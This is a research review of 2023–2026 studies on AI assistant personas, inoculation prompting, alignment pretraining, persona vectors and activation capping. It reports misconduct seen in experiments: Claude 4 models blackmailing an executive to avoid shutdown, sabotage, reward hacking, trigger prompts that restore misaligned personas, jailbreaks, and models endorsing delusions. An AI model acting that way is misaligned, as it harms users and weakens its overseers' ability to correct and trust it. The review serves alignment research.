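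The permission may also need to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on invented documents does not inoculate it against misalignment from reward hacking. Anthropic has used the prompt-based method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

### What brings the behaviour back

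Inoculation teaches the model to misbehave when the prompt contains the request, so repeating the request can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues added the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data. Seven of the ten models they trained claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the sentence wasn't in the prompt. With it, the rate was close to 100%, compared with 31% for models without inoculation.

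Other prompts also brought Hitler back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had an effect, probably because of its wording, since unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the training sentence also worked. Nardo's idea that a rule makes its violation more likely could also explain the effect of the prohibition, but not that of the unrelated prompts. With a different inoculation sentence, the persona returned only after very similar prompts.

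Insecure code gave a comparable result. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" sentence gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions, such as to be a direct, honest assistant. The same instructions did not affect the original model or one trained on secure code. Training on insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed harmless in the original control experiment, also led to some misalignment. When a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, although GPT-4o models stayed at 0.3%.

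Diluting the bad data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with safe recipes for other food. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another test, models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation seemed almost perfectly aligned until a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Then 25% of GPT-4o's answers and 43% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

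Later training on good data worked better but did not remove the behaviour entirely. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o still showed the behaviour at a rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That may be low enough to meet the ordinary-use standard.

Conditions closer to Anthropic's training reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the false answers, repeating the inoculating request produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, as a model does in reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6%, and sentences similar or opposite to the request no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each false answer lowered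 the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning typically includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives the model another innocent explanation for giving one.

Stronger protection may come with greater hidden risk. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the requests that protected best during training were also the strongest triggers afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more willing to follow requests for bad behaviour, but made no difference or helped in the other four.

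A developer could try to prevent users from entering the trigger, as a reader of Nardo's essay had proposed with a reserved token for truth. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a version of the method that ties the request to a password, which the developer can block after training. It also cites an experiment that tried to confine bad behaviour to a special token, but related cues in the surrounding text could still reactivate the behaviour.

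## 2025 and 2026: changing what the model reads about AI

Inoculation prompting changes what a training example implies about the assistant's character. What a model learns from the example also depends on how likely each character was beforehand, which pretraining determines. In 2023, Nardo worried that later models would train on Sydney's conversations and learn from them how AI assistants behave. If text showing bad AI behavior can have this effect, developers could also use text showing good AI behavior to make a good assistant more likely from the start.

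### Learning from a description

A model can learn a behaviour from descriptions of it alone. Suppose a model is trained on many articles saying that a certain chatbot always answers in German. When a prompt later addresses the model as that chatbot, it may answer in German, even though its training data included none of the chatbot's answers. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, called this out-of-context reasoning because the description is in the training data and not in the prompt. They trained models on descriptions of a test, without any examples, and were surprised that the models could pass it.

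They studied this ability as a possible danger, because a model that had read about jailbreaks during pretraining could try one on the reward model that grades its safety. But the same ability means a description of a good assistant can improve a real one, as the documents invented by Hu and colleagues did slightly. The wording may matter, since *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites evidence that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, such as a description of what an AI would never do.

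### Adding good and bad AIs to the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. One complete run cost about $35,000.

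For one model, the team removed documents that mentioned AI companies, AI safety organisations, machine-learning terms or film computers such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the web text.

For other models, the researchers kept the natural text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI does the right thing in one set and the wrong thing in the other, and both sets explain why it rejected the alternative.

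The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The team had built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts on AI safety. They held back the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, to see whether the effect would carry over.

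| What the model read about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices before post-training, held-back questions | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Natural text with AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
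| Good AIs added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

"At the end" means during a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. The last column covers the first set of questions, asked without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

Training on text about good AIs greatly reduced bad choices, and much of the gain survived after all the models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO on more than two million conversations. This post-training narrowed the differences between the models. Most of the other models improved, but the two trained on text about good AIs got worse, slightly if that text had appeared throughout the earlier training and much more if it had appeared only at the end. Tice and colleagues think they got worse because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test dealt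 with deception and power-seeking.

The model that had read about bad AIs throughout training ended up better than the model trained on natural text. This is hard to explain if documents simply add weight to the characters they describe. The team had no clear explanation, but suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Documents about bad AIs made the finished model worse only when they came late in training.

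The improvement is modest by the worst-case standard. Adding text about good AIs throughout cut the odds of a bad choice about eightfold before post-training and about 3.5-fold after it. If these odds behaved like the odds on a bad persona, a single hostile line like the one in the swindler example, which favours the bad persona 50 to 1, would more than cancel either gain. A choice between two answers is only a rough guide to persona weights, but the calculation gives an idea of how much larger the improvement would need to be.

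### The cost in ability and the effect of later training

Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% when the team added text about good AIs throughout training, and to 47% when they added it late. The team considers these drops minor, but some individual scores fell further. When the text was added throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Those two drops were smaller when the text was added late, but accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 53% to 47%. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

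To see whether the gain would last, the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on another 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models then made bad choices about as often as they had after post-training, with no sign of the return to pretrained behavior that Ji and colleagues had described. This is encouraging for the ordinary-use standard, although the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning on harmless data is a weak test of resistance to tampering.

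The gain did not protect against emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned four of the models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no choice of pretraining text consistently helped. Pretraining on good documents had changed the model's default behaviour, but not how it generalised from bad examples.

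### Whether the effect reaches realistic tasks

The questions in the main test have obvious answers. GPT-5.2 made the bad choice less than 1% of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to answer as a misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues treat this as a check that the questions are valid, but it also means a model can do well just by knowing what a good AI is supposed to say. The held-back questions make simple memorisation unlikely, but the same model wrote both sets in the same format and about similar risks. The team acknowledges that more realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their models could not handle.

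OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize* (2026) reports a test on a stronger pretrained model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs and another on the same number about bad AIs, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

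On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies did much better than the original models. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly performed the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The good-document copy did better on a blackmail test, but the bad-document copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tasks with tools, where a model could cheat or secretly break rules, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

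OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. If the documents mainly changed how likely the model thought good and bad AIs were, the two sets should have had opposite effects. The documents might also help a model notice that it is being tested, in which case a better score would not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

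The experiment doesn't rule out a larger benefit, because it used 340 million tokens of one kind of document, added after pretraining, and left out the safety training that a company would include. But it is the most direct outside test of these documents, and it gives little reason to expect them to work alone. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since conceded that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use.

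### Giving the assistant a voice from the start

The documents in these experiments describe AIs from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead inserted the assistant's own comments into ordinary pretraining text. Another language model read the beginning of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a constitution (a written list of values and rules) and citing the relevant articles. The team inserted the reflection where the model had stopped reading, preceded by the marker that would later open the assistant's turn in a conversation.

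They did this for about 10% of the documents, covering all those a classifier rated harmful and an equal number of tokens of harmless text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training data. In terms of the mixture, the model still learned to continue harmful text in the voice of its author, but it also learned that whoever speaks after the marker has certain values. This resembles the labelled pretraining of Korbak and colleagues, except that the marker indicates a speaker instead of the text's quality.

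The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. Two comparison models were trained without reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written in the assistant's intended voice.

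The team used a multiple-choice test to check whether the model followed the constitution, a set of moral dilemmas to check whether its values carried over to new situations, and eight sets of attacks to measure its resistance to jailbreaks. Models that read the reflections from the start did best on the constitution test and the dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models favoured learning and creativity.

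Starting the reflections early rather than in midtraining reduced risky choices on the dilemmas by 19 percentage points. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the reduction was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Against jailbreaks, reflections in midtraining alone worked at least as well as reflections from the start.

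These results seem to conflict with the finding that late documents capture most of the benefit, but the tests and documents differ. Tice and colleagues also got their best result, measured after post-training, by adding documents about good AIs throughout, though this was just 2 percentage points better than adding them only in the final stage. It is therefore unclear how much early training matters in general.

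### Connecting the voice to the assistant

Good reflections help only if the model plays the speaker of those reflections when it acts as the Assistant, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they replaced the fine-tuning data with ordinary answers from other sources, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. Matching the marker mattered much less than matching the style and content of the answers.

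In another experiment, they removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the fine-tuning data. The model with early reflections still cited it 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never did. So the fine-tuned assistant had kept something specific from pretraining, although about four-fifths of the effect depended on seeing the article again in fine-tuning.

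When the team changed the marker after training, or removed the internal direction associated with refusals, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, and the models with reflections lost the most. Their answers about values were less affected, and the models with early reflections still did best.

Further fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect. One set of direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time after it, depending on the model. Early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate near 2%. A developer can add these examples, but someone tampering with downloaded weights has no reason to.

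Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training determines which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values absent from pretraining. Their evidence supports a narrower claim about small models and one kind of fine-tuning. They did not test reinforcement learning, and they inferred values from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely.

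### Teaching Claude from its constitution

Anthropic has used related methods on commercial models. It has written a constitution for Claude, which the company's *Claude new constitution* treats as the final authority on how Claude should be and behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on teaching the model the constitution's contents.

The work began with a fictional scenario in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a company executive to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in this scenario the model acted on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations safety training hadn't covered, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In a related scenario, Claude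 Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

This is close to what Nardo's readers had said about genre. To change the stories the model could draw on, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act according to the constitution, then on ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant. The stories were not about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less in the test scenarios. A larger training set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

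Tice and colleagues had gotten poor results from fiction. Their stories included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, and they suspected that too much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories describe the AI's decisions and state of mind, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Anthropic's models were also more capable than those Tice and colleagues used. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories matter, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

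### Compared with training on sample answers

The researchers also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on sample answers. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Sample answers | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
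| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More answers of this second kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about the same |

Examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. One explanation is that many characters would take the same action. An assistant might resist blackmail because it cares about the victim, because it didn't notice the opportunity, or because it suspects a test. The assistant's reasons help show which character it is. Researchers at Anthropic make a similar argument for model spec midtraining, in which a model reads documents about its intended principles before it sees sample answers. They think sample answers alone don't determine what the model should learn from them.

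In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma rather than the assistant, yet the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment. Training on imitations of the test made misbehaviour rare in the test scenarios but did not fix the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

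The table does not show whether documents work better than sample answers, because the drop from 65% to 19% came from a different test and a different starting model. To compare formats directly, the researchers turned documents about the constitution into questions and answers. The model learned more facts about the constitution from the documents than from the questions and answers, and it invented fewer. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about the model's values. Combining the methods worked best.

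The improvement from documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to get better. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's experiment rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. The two results are compatible if good documents give later safety training a better starting point but do not replace it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, which fits the negative result in *Shallow Beliefs*.

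They also found a gap in persona binding. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests, but several other changes to its training may have contributed to that result. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

### Whether to remove discussion of misalignment

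Stories about bad AIs in the training data may make a model more likely to behave badly, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. One remedy is to remove those stories. The strongest evidence that ordinary web text has this effect is that when Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the training data, the rate of bad choices fell from 44.7% to 30.9%.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect matters little for finished assistants. The group had written a scenario in which AIs turn against their developers, and critics feared that later models would learn from it. The group replied that Claude behaves much more like the assistant it was trained to be than like the Terminator, and that simple post-training removed most of the cheating that Hu and colleagues had induced with documents. They expect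 reinforcement learning on difficult tasks to be a greater source of bad goals, because it rewards success however the model achieves it.

The later results partly support them. After post-training, removing text about AI from the web data lowered bad choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the system prompt, compared with 22 points for adding text about good AIs throughout training. But a reader of the group's post objected that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about blackmail a year after Claude 4's release.

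Removing text about AI also deprives the model of knowledge. The filter was deliberately broad, and technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered it most often. It also removed a news report about the ethics of military AI. The filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but those tests did not measure knowledge of AI. A model without that knowledge would be less useful for AI research, including research on how to detect deceptive models.

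The other objection is that a model might behave well only because it is ignorant. One of Nardo's readers had warned that a model that had never read about deceit might believe anything it was told. The filtered model's answers on personality tests were closer to chance, and Tice and colleagues think this is because it had little idea how an AI should behave. Their documents about good AIs often describe a temptation and explain why the AI resists it. Once the team had added these documents, filtering out the other documents about AI gave no consistent further benefit after post-training.

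Developers have options between keeping all text about AI in the training data and removing all of it. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still remove details of how they monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use these to avoid being caught. Young describes an experiment that trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a reserved token, but are otherwise aligned. The aim is to confine the bad character to that mode while still letting the model learn about it. As with inoculation, success depends largely on whether other cues can bring the character out.

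### Removing knowledge and removing a disposition

Filtering can work well when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from pretraining data and found that this made open-weight models more resistant to tampering. An attacker who makes a filtered model willing to help must still find the missing material and teach it to the model. This can be difficult because the model cannot infer the facts of a laboratory procedure from general knowledge, but an attacker who has the material can also put it in the prompt.

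A disposition is different because the model can rebuild it from knowledge it still needs. Understanding honesty requires understanding lying, which is the sounder part of Nardo's argument about flipped signs. Even a document about an AI that refuses to deceive its developers gives the model information about what deceiving them would involve.

In their emergent misalignment test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model, which had read almost nothing about malicious AIs, on bad medical advice. It then told a user that society should strictly enforce gender roles and that men should make most of the decisions. The model could draw on the plentiful text by and about domineering people that the filter had left in. To filter out this disposition as well as the biology, developers would have to remove most text showing human wrongdoing, and the model would then struggle to recognise wrongdoing.

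The researchers have since moved from removing bad characters to changing what bad training examples imply. O'Brien reports that they are testing a pretraining equivalent of inoculation, which gives the model an innocent explanation for misbehaviour before any appears in post-training. He describes the results so far as modestly positive.

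## 2026: how stable the assistant character is and how much it explains

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of its character, because a model that answers well might have answered badly if the prompt had been worded slightly differently. Anyone who has the weights can also record the model's internal activity while it answers. Since 2025, researchers have used such recordings to measure character traits, to track when a model shifts from the Assistant to other characters, and to keep it in the Assistant character. This last method changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so it is not prompting or fine-tuning.

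### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. To find one, researchers instruct the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect its answers to a set of questions. They also collect answers given under the opposite instruction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector for one layer of the network as

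v = average of h(x) over answers that show the trait − average of h(x) over answers that do not

where h(x) is the activity at that layer, averaged over the tokens of answer x. Adding a multiple of v to the activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that a model with high activity along the evil vector says it wants domination and would invite Hitler to dinner. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all move a model along the same vectors. Chen and colleagues also broke the evil vector down into finer features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which activate on pretraining text of those kinds.

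Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works like conditioning, since prompts and training shift the same internal quantities. But if one quantity controls how sycophantic a model is, anything that makes the model more sycophantic must change that quantity, whether or not the change follows Bayes' rule. Sycophancy is also a trait that many characters share, so a vector for it does not show that the model is choosing between whole characters.

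Zeng and colleagues looked for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The usual method of finding a trait's vector requires answers that show the trait, so it failed for evil in gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write any. When the team added the vector from a fine-tuned version to the original model, the original showed the trait, although some refusals remained in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Post-training had stopped the model from showing the trait when directly instructed to, but the model could still express it. The mixture argument predicts this for a character whose weight is small but positive.

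### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed adding a vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. This works like inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the added sentence. Because the vector already supplies the bad trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

The method preserves general knowledge, but in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that it also changes how often models refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination and tried different steering strengths. The table shows the success rate of HarmBench attacks and a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the finished models still hallucinated.

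| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The steering meant to reduce hallucination affected refusals much more. Tang and colleagues think that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that steering mostly undid this damage. The side effects of sycophancy steering were small and inconsistent. On Llama, successful HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with another set of unsafe requests fell. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could be noise. The large ones suggest that steering with a trait vector can change more than the intended trait, and that a developer who checked only hallucination and general knowledge would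 have missed the larger effect on refusals.

### The Assistant's place among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive. For each role they collected 1,200 answers, removed those where the model had not taken on the role, and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

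The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end of this direction, but near the middle of the other main directions. The team then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activity minus the average for the roles the model had fully adopted.

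Steering a model by moving its activity along the axis changed its behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in the same direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

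To find out whether post-training creates the axis, the researchers steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the axis taken from their post-trained versions. Each base model completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models more often wrote as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often described a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the base model could already play, as the persona view predicts.

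The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual role, not how good its character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. A single direction is also unlikely to capture everything about a character. Together, all the directions the team found explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity across ordinary chat answers, though much of the rest probably concerned subject matter and grammar. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies finer features that move a model between the Assistant and role-play. It uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale and does not claim that the axis is the one true direction for the Assistant.

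The Assistant's direction also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measures how similar the English vector for the Assistant is to those from other languages, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little, so a safeguard built around the English direction may be weaker in the latter.

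### Drift without an attacker

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns in which nobody was trying to make them misbehave. Other language models played the users and talked about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. All three models stayed close to the Assistant's usual position when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it when the simulated user confided emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious.

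This drift could do harm. In one conversation, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In others, models encouraged lonely users to withdraw from other people and missed or endorsed allusions to suicide. In a separate test, the team gave Qwen a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more likely the second was to be harmful, though the correlation was moderate. A model that stayed near the Assistant end very rarely gave a harmful answer.

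The movement was reversible, contrary to Nardo's claim that a bad character stays once it has appeared. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker of illegal financial information. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, the model's activity returned to the Assistant's range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused the next harmful request. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A simulated user's latest message partly reflects the earlier conversation, so these percentages do not rule out an effect of the history.

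Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that coding does not always keep a model in character. They took real programming sessions donated by developers, one with 1,242 user turns, and copied the conversation at several points. In each copy, they interrupted the task to ask the model a personal question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say early in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python and explain why after a long session.

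After one such session, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.3 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were, than after meaningless text of the same length. The change often appeared early and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the history of a particular session was not the cause. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual answers, though control tests suggested that other interruptions might do the same.

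These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured internal activity over much shorter conversations. A model that says it likes Python has changed its tone but has not become dangerous. Ding and colleagues did find practical problems, since some models also ignored formatting instructions and wrote longer answers. Their study shows that the Assistant's manner is easy to disturb, but provides little evidence about its values.

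### Holding the Assistant in place

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor for the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, the program replaces the activity h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activity lies along it, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the activity is at 2, the program adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. If the activity is at 8, the program leaves it alone.

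The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. With the best settings, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the team sent the capped models the user messages from the harmful conversations, the models questioned the delusions and suggested that lonely users talk to other people.

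Before capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them successful, which is far from the worst-case standard. The team chose the settings partly by using the same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the cap, so the method does not help meet the tamper standard.

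A floor could still have an advantage over ordinary steering. Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies that a fixed push against a bad persona only delays the point at which examples in the prompt overcome it. A floor pushes harder the further the activity falls below it, so more examples would not overcome it in the same way. But examples could change the model's behaviour along other directions, and Lu and colleagues did not test capping against very long prompts. They also studied only open-weight models without reasoning training, so it is unclear how well their results apply to the strongest commercial systems.

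### What the persona selection model predicts

Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out the persona selection model, which concerns how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant can explain while the model is playing it. They distinguish the Assistant, a character in a dialogue, from the network that writes the dialogue. They argue that one can predict what the whole system will do largely from the character's personality, beliefs and goals.

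They point to behaviour that makes sense for a character based on human text but that no developer would deliberately train. Asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, promised to deliver a customer's goods in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Because the researchers had prompted the model to name a secret goal, the answer shows where its ideas about AI characters come from but doesn't show that it has this goal.

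*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers a more controlled test. Its training stories contain a helpful character and a less helpful one, each with a distinctive way of reacting when someone who needs help is rude, such as starting to talk like a pirate. After training, the Assistant mostly picked up the more helpful character's habit. When a system prompt gave the model a sarcastic personality instead, it picked up more from the less helpful one. GPT-4.1 showed the habits less often than Kimi-K2.6 but followed the same pattern. If training had only taught the models to react to rudeness in a certain way, it should not have mattered so much which character had the habit.

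There are also two general reasons to expect personas to explain most of what assistants do. First, post-training is short compared with pretraining, so it may teach a model little that is new. Second, if a network can already imitate many kinds of agents, reusing that ability is the easiest way to produce the behavior its trainers want. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. Many of those features involve things like refusals, which pretraining would have taught very little about.

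The evidence on how much post-training can teach is mixed. Marks and colleagues describe one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models learned to solve chess puzzles they apparently could not solve before. Reinforcement learning can also produce skilled goal-directed play in networks never trained on human text, so it does not need personas to work.

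### A simulator or an agent with its own aims

If the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system, making the Assistant good is enough. If the network also has aims of its own, a developer could remove every bad character from the mixture and still have a dangerous model. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has such aims and describe a range of possible answers.

At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system or the laws of physics. It runs the simulation the Assistant lives in but has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves its own goals, which may be incomprehensible.

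Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob on that subject and as Alice on all others. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he did not know, so a search for signs of a lying character might find nothing, even though the system as a whole would be deceiving the user.

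The danger could also lie in the story the network predicts. A helpful assistant might slowly become corrupt as the plot unfolds, even though the Assistant has no such plan at the outset. Such a plot would be hard to find by studying the Assistant's present values. Nardo's fear is similar, except that Nardo's waluigi is deceptive from the start.

There is some evidence against a hidden agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as though it were part of a programmer's notebook file. Outside the chat format, post-trained models generally continue text much as base models do and show no consistent goals. But users would meet a hidden agent in the chat format, so the lack of one elsewhere is only partly reassuring.

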